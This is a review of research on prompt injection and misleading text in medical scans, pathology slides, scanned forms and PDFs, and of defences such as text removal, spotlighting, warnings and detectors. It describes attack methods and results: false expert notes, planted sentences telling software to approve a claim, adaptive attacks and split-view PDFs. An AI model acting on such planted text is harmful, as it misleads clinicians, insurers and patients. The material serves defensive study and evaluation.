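*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) compared commands with false findings in written patient records. The study used 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a passage to each record arguing for a wrong answer, either by instructing the model or by trying to persuade it. In one system, where several AI agents can discuss a case before deciding, the best existing defences stopped the instructions. A note that attributed the wrong answer to expert consensus still succeeded in 31% of cases with a Qwen model and 44% with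 a Llama model. The note read like an ordinary clinical judgement and contained no command for the defences to detect.

The models could usually recognise the problem if asked about it directly. When Sakib and colleagues had them check the passage against the patient's symptoms and test results, they rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases in which they had just followed it. This led to a defence with four steps:

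1. A language model separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. It checks whether any of those judgements supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, it tests each judgement against the findings alone.
4. The software deletes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

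Attack success on the exam questions fell from as much as 61% without a defence to between 4% and 7%. Accuracy on records with no attack changed by less than half a percentage point.

To apply this to scans, a model would examine the picture with the writing covered and then compare the report with what it found. The check depends on how well the model reads scans. The median model in Akbasli and colleagues' study reported a tumour in 41% of healthy brains with no attack, so in those cases its own reading would confirm the false report.

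Specialist training may help with this. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly one million brain-imaging studies from routine care. It diagnosed abnormalities better than leading general-purpose models and was better at resisting misleading clinical assumptions than models from OpenAI and Google. Such assumptions resemble a false report, but this result does not show that the model would resist false text inside a scan.

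Software can check a report's provenance without interpreting the scan, by looking for a named author and a matching entry in the hospital's records. A genuine report should have both. Akbasli and colleagues recommend controls of this kind, and Paul and colleagues suggest using provenance as evidence from outside the image, but neither team tested it.

### What a protective prompt leaves behind

Akbasli and colleagues tested a multi-stage protective prompt, which they call immune prompting. Against hidden text, it reduced the median attack success rate from 57% to 44% and raised median accuracy from 43% to 56%. Median accuracy on clean scans was 69%, so the prompt recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the attack. The median false-positive rate fell from 84% to 67%, but three of the ten models still reported a tumour in every healthy brain.

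Zhang and colleagues tried a different prompt that asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. With false text on screen, this prompt raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% and lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 77%. There were only ten clips, each tested three times, so o4-mini-high's 13-point drop amounts to about four answers.

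The intermediate steps were often wrong too. With the false text present, o4-mini-high judged the flow of blood correctly in 37% of answers and the amount in 33%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts the model's perception before it reaches a decision. The model may instead accept the false statement first and then write a description to match. Either way, a monitor that looks for contradictions between the steps and the verdict would miss cases where both are wrong. It might catch some errors by Qwen 2.5-VL, which still recognised the colour of blood in 87% of answers but gave the right verdict in only 67%.

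The effect of the remaining false positives depends on how many patients are healthy. As an illustration, take 1,000 brain scans, of which 100 show a tumour and 900 do not, and apply Akbasli and colleagues' median false-positive rates:

| Condition | Calculation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scans | 900 × 0.41 | 369 |
| Hidden text in every scan, with the protective prompt | 900 × 0.67 | 603 |
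| Hidden text in every scan, no defence | 900 × 0.84 | 756 |

The prompt prevents 153 false alarms but still leaves 234 more than with clean scans. Even if the model found all 100 tumours under attack, only 100 of its 703 positive results, or about 14%, would be correct. The model is not much use on clean scans either. At the median sensitivity of 79%, 79 of its 448 positive results, or about 18%, would be correct.

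An attacker would probably alter only a few patients' scans, so the totals would barely change and the harm would fall on those patients. Akbasli and colleagues want hospitals to require human verification, which works against false alarms if a radiologist rereads every scan that the model marks as positive. An instruction of the kind Clusmann and colleagues tested produces the opposite error, in which the model reports a tumour as healthy tissue. To catch these errors too, the radiologist would have to read all 1,000 scans.

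## Removing the writing from medical images

If false text can override what a scan shows, a hospital could delete the text before giving the image to a model. Hospitals already use software to delete patients' names from images before sharing them for research. Whether that software could also protect a model depends on how much text it misses and how much useful text it removes.

### The text on clinical images

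Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring AI-based System Design for Pixel-level Protected Health Information Detection*, sorted the text on scans into 16 categories. Six identify the patient, such as names, dates and record numbers. The other ten include the patient's weight, the type of examination, the scanner's settings and the diagnosis. Much of this text has a practical use:

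| Text or mark | Where it appears | Use |
|---|---|---|
| "L" or "R" | X-rays and other scans | Shows which side of the body is which |
| Patient's position, such as "semi-upright" | X-rays | Helps a doctor judge how fluid and organs have shifted |
| Slice and contrast labels | CT and MRI scans | Show where a slice lies and whether the patient received a contrast agent |
| Measurements and calipers (marks at the ends of a measured structure) | Ultrasound | Record the size of an organ, a lesion or a fetus |
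| Depth setting | Ultrasound | Gives the scale of the picture |
| Name, date of birth, record number | Most types of image | Match the image to the patient |
| Pen marks | Pathology slides | Record tumour stage or lymph node counts, or mark tissue for further tests |

Hospitals often require annotations on ultrasound images, especially when a patient moves to another hospital, according to *Ultrasonic Image's Annotation Removal* (2023).

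### Pen marks that mislead without an attacker

Pathologists routinely write on glass slides. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, in *A pen mark is all you need*, tested whether these notes could mislead vision-language models. They released the study in December 2024, and the journal *NEJM AI* published it in 2025 as *Incidental Prompt Injections on Vision-Language Models in Real-Life Histopathology*.

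The team first checked how common pen marks are. Of 3,795 slides in a public cancer collection, an average of 11.6% had them, with rates from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. At five German pathology institutes, the average was 18.1%, and two-thirds of the marked slides contained readable text.

The experiments used images from 72 cases and collected 3,888 answers from three models. For 42 of the cases, the team added handwriting beside the tissue that gave either the correct answer or a false one. They also tested each image without a label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

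| Task and label | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of a bowel tumour, no label | 38 | 50 | 68 |
| Number of lymph nodes with cancer, no label | 31 | 36 | 23 |
| Mutation in a thyroid tumour, no label | 60 | 93 | 38 |
| All three tasks, correct label | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| All three tasks, false label | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which identified the thyroid mutation in 93% of its answers when there was no label, never identified it when the label was false. The models also accepted false labels for tumour stage, even though these were at least two steps away from the correct stage.

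Text that was not a diagnosis had a similar effect. The team added the logo of an invented prostate or ovarian cancer centre to 30 slides and asked which of five organs the cancer came from. Accuracy was 18% to 43% without a logo, 90% to 100% when the logo named the correct organ, and 0% to 9% when it named the wrong one.

Clusmann and colleagues told the models to look only at the tissue because labels and watermarks could be misleading, but this did not solve the problem. With misleading text, accuracy rose from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed at 0% for GPT-4o. With correct text, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 91% to 100%, so the warning may have made it rely on the text more. The models could also flag a conflict between text and tissue, but false labels significantly increased the number of flags only in the mutation task.

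An ethical reminder had helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet resist planted instructions to call a tumour healthy. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that a pen mark raises less suspicion because slides normally have labels, and that choosing between plausible diagnoses poses no ethical conflict.

They propose cropping out the background or covering the labels, but tested neither. Cropping to the tissue would probably have removed most of the added handwriting, which was in the emptiest part of each image. It would not remove marks on the tissue, and 44.7% of the marked slides at the German institutes had a marked region of tissue.

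Models specially trained in pathology are presumably less easily misled, according to *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, a summary by EKFZ for Digital Health, which co-led the study. Newer general-purpose models are not necessarily better, since a single false word misled the 2026 models that Güler and colleagues tested on skin lesions.

### How hospitals remove text

Most hospital scans are in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. A DICOM file has a header, with fields for details such as the patient's name, and the pixels of the image. Text is "burned in" when it is part of the pixels. Hospitals can remove it with a form of OCR-stripping:

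1. A detector finds the text and draws a box around each piece.
2. OCR converts the contents of each box into characters, and a set of rules or a language model decides whether they identify the patient.
3. The software blacks out the boxes that do.

Some tools skip the second step and cover all the text. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), part of the DICOM standard, allows this but warns that it may remove useful information, such as annotations staff added by hand. The standard also requires the software to change the pixels themselves. If the software only placed a black shape over the text in a separate layer, the receiving system might ignore that layer and pass the original text to a model.

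Other tools avoid OCR. One is the *SlicerUltrasound DICOM Anonymizer* from NA-MIC, a community that develops open-source medical imaging software. Three US hospitals have used it on more than 1,000 patient exams. The user selects the type of ultrasound probe, and the software applies a matching template to mask the text. This avoids errors from misreading words, but any text outside the masked area stays in the image.

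*OsiriXGPT* describes a program that runs on the hospital's own computer, strips the image's header and uses OCR to cover text in the image before sending it to a commercial OpenAI model. Its developers tested the covering step on 210 MRI images with invented names and birth dates. They added this step to protect privacy, but it could also remove a planted instruction.

### How much text the software misses

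A removal tool can miss text that it should remove, or remove something that it should keep. In the table below, the missed share is 1 − recall. The wrongly selected share is the part of the tool's selections that it should have left alone, or 1 − precision. *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines* (Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues, 2025) follows up the earlier work from the same company, Bayer. Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (*From Redaction to Restoration*, 2026) tried to remove all text, while the Bayer teams looked only for text that identified the patient.

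| Study and tool | Images | Missed | Wrongly selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, January 2025: text detector, EasyOCR and GPT-4o | 1,000 | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Same test: Microsoft's Presidio | 1,000 | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Truong and colleagues, November 2025: text detector, EasyOCR and GPT-4o | 550 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Same test: text detector, EasyOCR and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 550 | 14.2% | 28.1% |
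| Kline and colleagues, 2026: neural network for finding text | 29,876 | 6.1% | 14.6% |

*OsiriXGPT* also uses Presidio, although its set-up may differ. All the identifying text in these tests was invented, because researchers cannot publish real patients' names.

The best results look less reassuring for a whole image. If a tool has a 98% chance of catching each piece of text, independently of the others, it will clear an image with ten pieces only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. Rempe, Heine and colleagues counted whole images in *De-identification of medical imaging data* (2025). Their tool, which covers all the text it finds without interpreting it, fully cleared 83.59% of 262 ultrasound images, leaving 43 with some text visible.

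An overall score can hide such failures. In 2024 the US National Cancer Institute and its partners ran the MIDI-B challenge, which tested software for removing patients' details from image headers and pixels. Pei, Sutton and colleagues report in *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025) that the ten teams in the final scored between 97.91% and 99.93%. But only 15 of the 581,265 checks tested whether a team had hidden burned-in text, and the team with the highest overall score made errors in 11 of them. Four teams made none, but 15 cases are too few to show that a tool is reliable, because one that fails 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right.

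The challenge also included 29,471 checks that software had left other images unchanged. Four teams passed all of them, while the worst team failed 864, or 2.9%. Only one team made no errors in either hiding or preserving pixels. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025), which describes another entry, calls better removal of burned-in text the most pressing remaining problem and says progress requires a larger set of real-world examples.

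Nobody in these tests hid the names on purpose, so the error rates do not show how well the tools would withstand an adaptive attack.

### When the tool and the model read differently

Stripping text with OCR is least useful when the OCR software cannot read text that the vision-language model can. In the November study, Truong and colleagues tested different systems on text cropped from medical images, and EasyOCR had a word error rate of 29%, compared with 3% for GPT-4o. Misreading a word does no harm if the tool covers all the text it finds, but a tool that chooses what to cover by its meaning may leave a misread name or sentence in place.

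Using a vision-language model for OCR slightly improved most results on the more difficult images, but not on those with clear text. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had trouble with very small crops, where a wrong digit could make a date look like a harmless serial number. A planted instruction could also target a language model that decides what to remove, but none of these studies tested this.

A privacy tool would not be a good defence against false findings, even with perfect OCR. Truong and colleagues classify a diagnosis as text that does not identify the patient, so a tool that follows their categories would keep it. The software would remove the patient's name but leave a false tumour stage or a false statement that the liver is healthy.

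### Text over anatomy and lost information

Ultrasound annotations often lie directly over the anatomy being examined, so covering them can hide a lesion or the edge of an organ. In one image from the MIDI-B challenge, the software covered anatomy along with the text. In another, it wrongly removed "SEMI-UPRIGHT" as personal information.

Kline and colleagues' system blacks out the text, then fills the gaps using either a simple method that extends the surrounding pixels inward or an image generator that produces plausible tissue. It leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. A classifier could still identify the type of scan almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.998 out of 1 with every method. But telling an X-ray from an ultrasound is much easier than finding a small tumour. If text covered a tumour, the generator could fill the gap with healthy-looking tissue.

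Their system also saves the removed words in a separate file for later reference. This preserves measurements, but it would also preserve a planted sentence. NA-MIC's *Fan mask and OCR bound box editing*, a 2026 project, instead extracts only useful details that do not identify the patient, such as scan depth, and has a person check the result.

### How removal affects accuracy

Removing annotations can make a model less accurate, even when the task does not require reading. Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, trained a classifier to recognise standard views of a fetus's head, abdomen and thigh bone. After training on annotated images, it scored 97.0% on other annotated images but 85.6% on images without annotations. The text and calipers differ between views, so the classifier had learned to use them as clues. Training on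 images with the annotations removed raised its score on the unannotated images to as much as 93.8%. The unannotated test images were also of lower quality, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

Removing the writing did not always improve accuracy. On images from another country, accuracy stayed at about 80%. When the training set already included some unannotated images, covering the annotations with black boxes lowered accuracy on these images from 84.7% to 80.9%.

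Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, made a more direct comparison by testing the same images with and without annotations. Their model outlined organs and other structures in ultrasound images. They measured how closely its outline matched a doctor's with the Dice score:

2 × area of overlap ÷ (area of the model's outline + area of the doctor's outline).

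A score of 100% is a perfect match. Removing the annotations lowered the average score from 77.0% to 70.9% for images of the head and from 93.8% to 91.8% for the thigh bone. In videos where the picture was frozen while a clinician added text and calipers, the model's outline changed even though the anatomy had not. A version trained on cleaned images was much more stable.

These were specialised image models, so the size of the effect may differ for general vision-language models. The pen-mark study gives some idea of how removing labels would affect the accuracy of general models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the correct tumour stage in 50% of answers without a label, and followed the label when there was one. Removing labels would therefore improve its accuracy on that task only if more than half of them were false. But a model that repeats the label is no use to a doctor who wants a second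 opinion.

### Keeping text separate from the pixels

DICOM files can keep text without burning it into the image. The header has fields for the patient's details, and a file can store annotations as graphics or overlays, which viewing software displays on top of the image. Software can hide or delete these annotations without using OCR or damaging the image. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2022a* (2022) notes that deleting all such annotations may be more practical than sorting them.

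Keeping text in separate fields also preserves some information about its source. A value in the patient-name field has a defined meaning, and a hospital can check it against its own records. Once software draws the name into the pixels, nothing in the image shows whether the software or someone else added it.

Hospitals often lose this separation when they export an image. Truong and colleagues made one of their test sets by displaying header details over scans in an ordinary DICOM viewer and saving the result. Most of the images had 10 to 30 pieces of text, and one had 41. When a hospital exports images this way for a vision-language model, it adds text that its privacy software must then find.

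Text can be false even when it is stored in a separate field. Güler and colleagues' models also treated false words in a file's metadata as true, so a hospital would have to control who can write to each field. The field that records whether an image has burned-in text can also be wrong, because NEMA's standard requires software to set it to "NO" after cleaning, even though the software may have missed some text. *QICOM* (2026) describes an image-analysis program that cannot detect burned-in text, so it relies on this field and refuses most DICOM images unless the field is set to "NO". This precaution is sensible, but it cannot catch text that an earlier tool missed.

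### One ultrasound image under three policies

Suppose an ultrasound image of a liver shows the patient's name, a measurement of 23 mm for a lesion, and a planted sentence falsely calling the lesion harmless. A doctor tells the model that the lesion measured 18 mm last year, and asks whether it has grown and whether it looks suspicious. If the removal software works perfectly, the three policies have these results:

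| Policy | Text the model sees | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all text | None | Judges the lesion from the picture, but cannot reliably say whether it has grown |
| Remove names | Measurement and planted sentence | Reports growth of 5 mm, but may call the lesion harmless |
| Keep all text | Name, measurement and planted sentence | Same as above, and the model also receives the patient's name |

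Removing names protects the patient's privacy but does nothing to stop the attack. Removing everything stops the attack but leaves the first question unanswered.

Many ultrasound machines can also save measurements in a structured report, separate from the image. The hospital could then remove all text from the pixels and give the model the 23 mm from that report. The model could answer the first question without receiving the planted sentence, as long as the attacker could not alter the report. If the measurement existed only in the pixels, staff would have to copy it before the software removed it.

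## Scanned forms, documents and slides: warnings, markers and OCR transcripts

Software can delete the writing on a liver scan and leave the liver visible, but deleting the writing on a form leaves only an empty grid. A defence for documents therefore has to keep the words and get the model to treat some of them differently from others.

Suppose an insurer receives a scanned claim form for water damage. A clerk gives it to a vision-language model and asks it to copy the claim into the company's system, following the filling-in notes printed on the form. Four pieces of text matter:

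| Text on the form | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Policy number 4471 208 635 | Copy it exactly |
| "Attach receipts here" | Leave it alone, because it is meant for the customer |
| A note to write dates as day/month/year | Follow it, because the clerk asked for this |
| A planted sentence telling any software that reads the form to approve the claim | Disregard it and tell the clerk |

Three of the four are instructions, and only one is an attack. Even "attach receipts here" could cause trouble, since a model with access to the customer's files might look for receipts to attach. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) call it an accidental injection when a model acts on words that someone wrote for a human reader.

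### Warnings and reminders

If the clerk's request warned the model not to follow instructions in the document, a model that obeyed the warning exactly would ignore both the planted sentence and the note about dates. The clerk could make an exception for notes on how to fill in the form, but then an attacker could write the planted sentence as one of those notes.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two warnings for models that see text in their surroundings. The strict one tells the model to ignore all such text, and the loose one tells it to ignore only text that is irrelevant or potentially harmful. The study found a trade-off between robustness and usability. On the insurance form, the strict warning would tell the model to ignore even the policy number, while the loose one would work only if the model could already tell which sentence was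 harmful.

On typed documents, warnings have done little. Hines and colleagues found that a warning made almost no difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo. *PISmith* (2026) reports averages over 13 sets of tasks for a small open model, Qwen3-4B. A fixed attack succeeded 85% of the time with no defence and 83% with a warning. Repeating the user's task after the document, a technique called sandwiching, lowered the rate to 76%. Neither defence lowered task accuracy by more than about one point. Neither helped against an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, which succeeded on its first attempt in 91% to 92% of cases with or without them.

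### Spotlighting typed text

Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, describe three versions of spotlighting, the first of which is ordinary delimiting:

- Delimiting puts a marker before the document and another after it.
- Marking replaces every space with a special character, so that the form would begin "Policy^number^4471^208^635".
- Encoding converts the whole text into another notation. In base64, a standard way of writing data with 64 characters, "Policy" becomes "UG9saWN5".

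The team tested all three methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with one particular word. An attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so a summary that merely mentioned the word did not count. Delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo, from about 60%. Marking reduced it to 3.1% for summarising the document and 8.0% for answering questions about it. Encoding reduced it to 0.0% and 1.8%, respectively.

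Marking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them badly because the model made mistakes when decoding the text. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of the tests, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. Even a rare decoding mistake matters for the insurance form, because one wrong digit in the policy number could point to someone else's policy.

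An attacker who learns which markers a developer uses can imitate them, and for this reason Hines and colleagues advise against plain delimiting. They suggest choosing new markers at random for every request. If a marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, the chance of guessing it is

1 ÷ Nᵏ.

With five characters from a set of 30, that is about one in 24 million.

But an attacker doesn't have to guess the marker. A persuasive instruction may be enough. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle tasks such as email and bank payments. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time. Attacks that an automated search adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found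 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

These results probably apply to the weakest version of spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as the use of delimiters, and *RAISED* (2026), which uses AgentDojo's implementation as a baseline, explains that this implementation wraps each tool output in a pair of markers. Putting markers between words or encoding the text may hold up better, but these results don't measure either method.

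Google's experience with marking is not encouraging, though. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes inserting a special token after every eight characters of incoming emails. Experiments indicated that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger attacks. If so, the marking may just have made those phrases harder for the model to recognise, without teaching it much about where the text came from, and an attack worded differently might still work.

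Hines and colleagues themselves compare spotlighting to an old weakness of the telephone network. Phone companies once sent control signals down the same line as the conversation, at frequencies speech rarely reached. This prevented accidental signals, but people who could produce the right tones made free long-distance calls. The companies solved the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel, which current language models don't have.

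Adaptive attacks still work on the models of late 2026. The most robust model tested in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget.

### What carries over to a picture

A warning works the same way for a scan as for an email, because the developer types it in both cases. Developers can also use markers with a scan, but only around the whole image, so the markers cannot separate a planted sentence from a policy number on the same page.

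Marking is harder because software would have to find every gap between the words on the form and draw a symbol there without covering any handwriting. The model might then read the symbol as part of the policy number. If Google's explanation is right, marking would also lose most of its effect, because a picture has no word tokens to break up. Software cannot encode the words on the page until it has converted them into characters. Nobody appears to have published a test of spotlighting that marks the words inside an image.

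So the stronger versions need an OCR transcript first. The insurer could then mark or encode everything on the form, and the model could still read the policy number. But that would include the date note, which the prompt would tell the model not to follow. The simplest solution is for the clerk to type the date rule into the request.

### A test on 100 scanned documents

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these defences on images. It used 100 pages from DocVQA, a collection of scanned documents with questions about them. The model had to answer one question per page and had access to a tool the question did not require, such as one for paying bills. For each page, an automated search revised a short added text until the model used the tool as the attacker wanted or the search ran out of attempts. An attack succeeded only if the model called the tool the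 attacker intended, with exactly the intended details.

For the transcript defences, another model, GPT-5-mini, read the page. In the filtered version it also had to leave out anything that looked like a planted instruction. The table gives attack success rates in per cent:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Warning that text in images is data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
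| Warning to use only tools the user asks for | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| Heavy image compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Shrinking the image and enlarging it again | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| Filtered transcript | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| Filtered transcript and a warning | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Unfiltered transcript between two warnings | 21 | 6 | 5 |

With 100 pages, a rate of 47% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the smaller differences mean little. The larger differences show that the same defence can work well for one model and hardly at all for another. A warning about tools cut the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 47% to 8% but did not change the rate for GPT-5.5.

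Chen and colleagues gave the model the transcript in addition to the image, so the planted text was still on the page even when the filter had removed it from the transcript. This probably explains why filtering alone did so little. Adding a warning to the filtered transcript helped far more, at least for Claude and Gemini. In the last row, the model could read the planted text both on the page and in the transcript, yet the attack succeeded less often than with the filtered transcript alone. The warnings seem to account for much of the drop in successful attacks. It is unclear how much the transcript adds, because the wording of the warnings differs from row to row.

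Chen and colleagues prepared all the attacks against undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences. Without defences, text reused from earlier successful attacks worked in 6% of cases on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and tuning it to the particular model raised that to 47%. Tuning attacks to the defences could similarly raise the 5% and 6% in the last row.

They also don't report how many of the DocVQA questions the models still answered correctly. The warnings may reduce accuracy only slightly. Shrinking and enlarging the images, which worked best on GPT-5.5, could reduce it seriously, because blurring that makes planted text hard to read also obscures the small print on a claim form.

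The set-up probably favoured the attacker because the image was part of the user's message. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to work less well when the image comes from a tool, since models are trained to give tool outputs less authority, but they did not test this. None of these studies tested a defence on slides or presentation files.

### Sending only the transcript

A stricter design would withhold the image and give the model only the transcript. The insurer could then mark, encode or filter the transcript like any other text, and the model could not bypass the filter by reading the planted sentence from the image.

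The model would also lose whatever OCR does not capture. The transcript would contain "attach receipts here" but not whether a receipt is stapled to the box. It might leave out a signature or a tick, or put an amount next to the wrong label. The model would also repeat OCR mistakes, because it could not check the transcript against the image. If the software reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, a ten-digit policy number comes out wrong in about 10% of cases (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

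Filters can lower task accuracy, as tests on typed text have shown. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which mainly proposes turning text into a picture, also compares earlier defences. One of them, DataFilter, rewrites a document to remove planted instructions. On GPT-5.4 it reduced the attack success rate from 87.5% to 12.5%, but task accuracy fell from 99% to 87%. PromptLocate, which finds suspicious passages and deletes only those, kept accuracy at 99% but left the attack success rate at 85.7%.

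*PISmith* found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B, and the rate for DataFilter rose from 22% under a fixed attack to 49% under the trained attacker. Accuracy with no attack fell from 74% to 63%. On the insurance form, a cautious filter would remove the date note along with the planted sentence, and the clerk would not know anything was missing.

### Detectors and ordinary instructions

A detector leaves the text as it is and decides whether the model should receive it. It is usually a small classifier that scores each text. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the text or asks a person to review it. Most detectors take characters as input, so for a scan they too depend on a transcript.

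"Attach receipts here" is just as much an instruction as the planted sentence. Conversely, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that several detectors gave the attacks in BIPIA, a widely used collection, about the same scores as harmless text. Many of these attacks were requests such as recommending a book or translating a reply. A detector that lets them through is arguably right, since they are attacks only because of who put them there, and the wording doesn't reveal that.

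Over-defence is when a detector flags harmless text because it resembles an attack. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this called NotInject. It uses trigger words, a filtered list of words that occur much more often in attacks than in normal requests. Language models wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, with 113 sentences of each kind. Some newer safety classifiers do well on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the sentences with one or two trigger words and 2.65% of those with three. Granite, the worst of the models compared, flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three.

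However, short sentences are a poor guide to what happens in use. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on the harmless tool outputs an agent would receive while completing AgentDojo's tasks. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The last column of the table shows how many attacks each detector caught when Liu set its threshold to give false alarms on 1% of harmless outputs. All figures are percentages.

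| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 |

PIGuard's developers wanted to reduce over-defence, yet it gave its highest possible attack score to a message confirming a new password. It caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA at the same false-alarm rate, but Liu found more than a thousand BIPIA inputs in its training data. Horizon-Labs did best on the agent tasks after training on similar documents and tool responses. An insurer would therefore learn little from a detector's published score and more from running the detector on a few thousand of the insurer's own old claim forms.

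Liu tested only fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapted them would get more through. Some kinds of attack already get past detectors more often. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), detectors caught 40% to 71% of several kinds of malicious text containing explicit instructions, but at most 8% of text in which the instruction was missing or buried in other material. If the planted sentence on the form stated that a supervisor had already approved the claim, most detectors would probably pass it. Running several detectors at once doesn't easily solve this, because they tend to flag different harmless texts, so the combined false alarm rate is nearly the sum of their individual rates.

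Long documents and documents full of instructions are especially hard to screen. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested detectors on long texts cut into sections and found none with a good balance between false alarms and misses. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a combined defence flagged 5.7% of harmless documents, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical manuals. Claim forms contain similar language, so they may be wrongly flagged too.

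A large general-purpose model can also act as the detector. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-alarm rate of the leading models, flagging 3.8% to 4.8% of harmless web pages. If the insurer received 10,000 forms a month, ten of them with planted sentences, and the model flagged 4% of the harmless ones, staff would get about 400 false alarms. Even if the model caught all ten attacks, only one in 41 flagged forms would contain one. Whether checking the flagged forms is worthwhile depends on how much a wrongly approved claim costs.

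*BrowseSafe++* also gives a reason to make the check a separate step. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, it had flagged the same page as an attack in a separate test. So the models often failed to use an ability they had, much as Sakib and colleagues found with false notes in patient records.

### Files that people and software read differently

If the customer sends the form as a PDF, the clerk and the model may not see the same content. A PDF contains instructions for drawing the page, along with information that lets software extract the text for searching, copying or reading aloud. The standard doesn't require the two to agree, so the clerk might see a claim for €840 while the model receives €8,400.

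Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, call such files split-view PDFs. They identified 25 kinds of mismatch, or gaps. In some, the extracted text contains words that do not appear on the page. In others, it has the right words in the wrong order, or different characters. The planted material included false statements and wrong answers, but no instructions to the model.

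They tested seven commercial AI services in March 2026, using models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every service was open to some of the 25 gaps, from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. A gap counted if it misled the model at least once in ten attempts. That is a low bar, but in 161 of the 169 successful combinations of gap, task and service, the model was wrong at least eight times out of ten. In 1,260 control runs with ordinary versions of the same files, no model gave the attacker's answer.

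The cause is mostly the software that prepares the file. Three Anthropic models of different sizes were vulnerable to the same 15 gaps. Liu and Ming found that GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's own service and 17 through Microsoft's. A better model, a warning or a marker would not help much, because the model already correctly treats the extracted text as data, and the error is in that text.

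Converting every page to an image before the model reads it closes these gaps, because the model then receives what the clerk sees. Gemini's web chat apparently did this for short files. None of the 25 gaps could be exploited in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 could at 120 pages. The service seems to have switched to extracting text, perhaps to save money, and gave the user no sign of the change.

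Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that looks for the file structures behind the gaps. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with over 20 seconds for converting the pages to images and running OCR. But one of its rules flagged 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers, and the 30 flagged papers they inspected by hand were all harmless. They recommend using the scanner to decide which files need a closer look. The page itself still needs checking. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that a detector that reads only the embedded text can miss an attack in the visible page, while one that relies on OCR can miss text hidden in the file.

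Image files can have the same problem. Some photo formats store a standard version of a picture along with the data needed to show another version on brighter screens. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) made files whose two versions had different content. They gave these files to five AI agents with tasks such as sending emails and scheduling events, and the agents did what the hidden version called for in 95% to 100% of cases.

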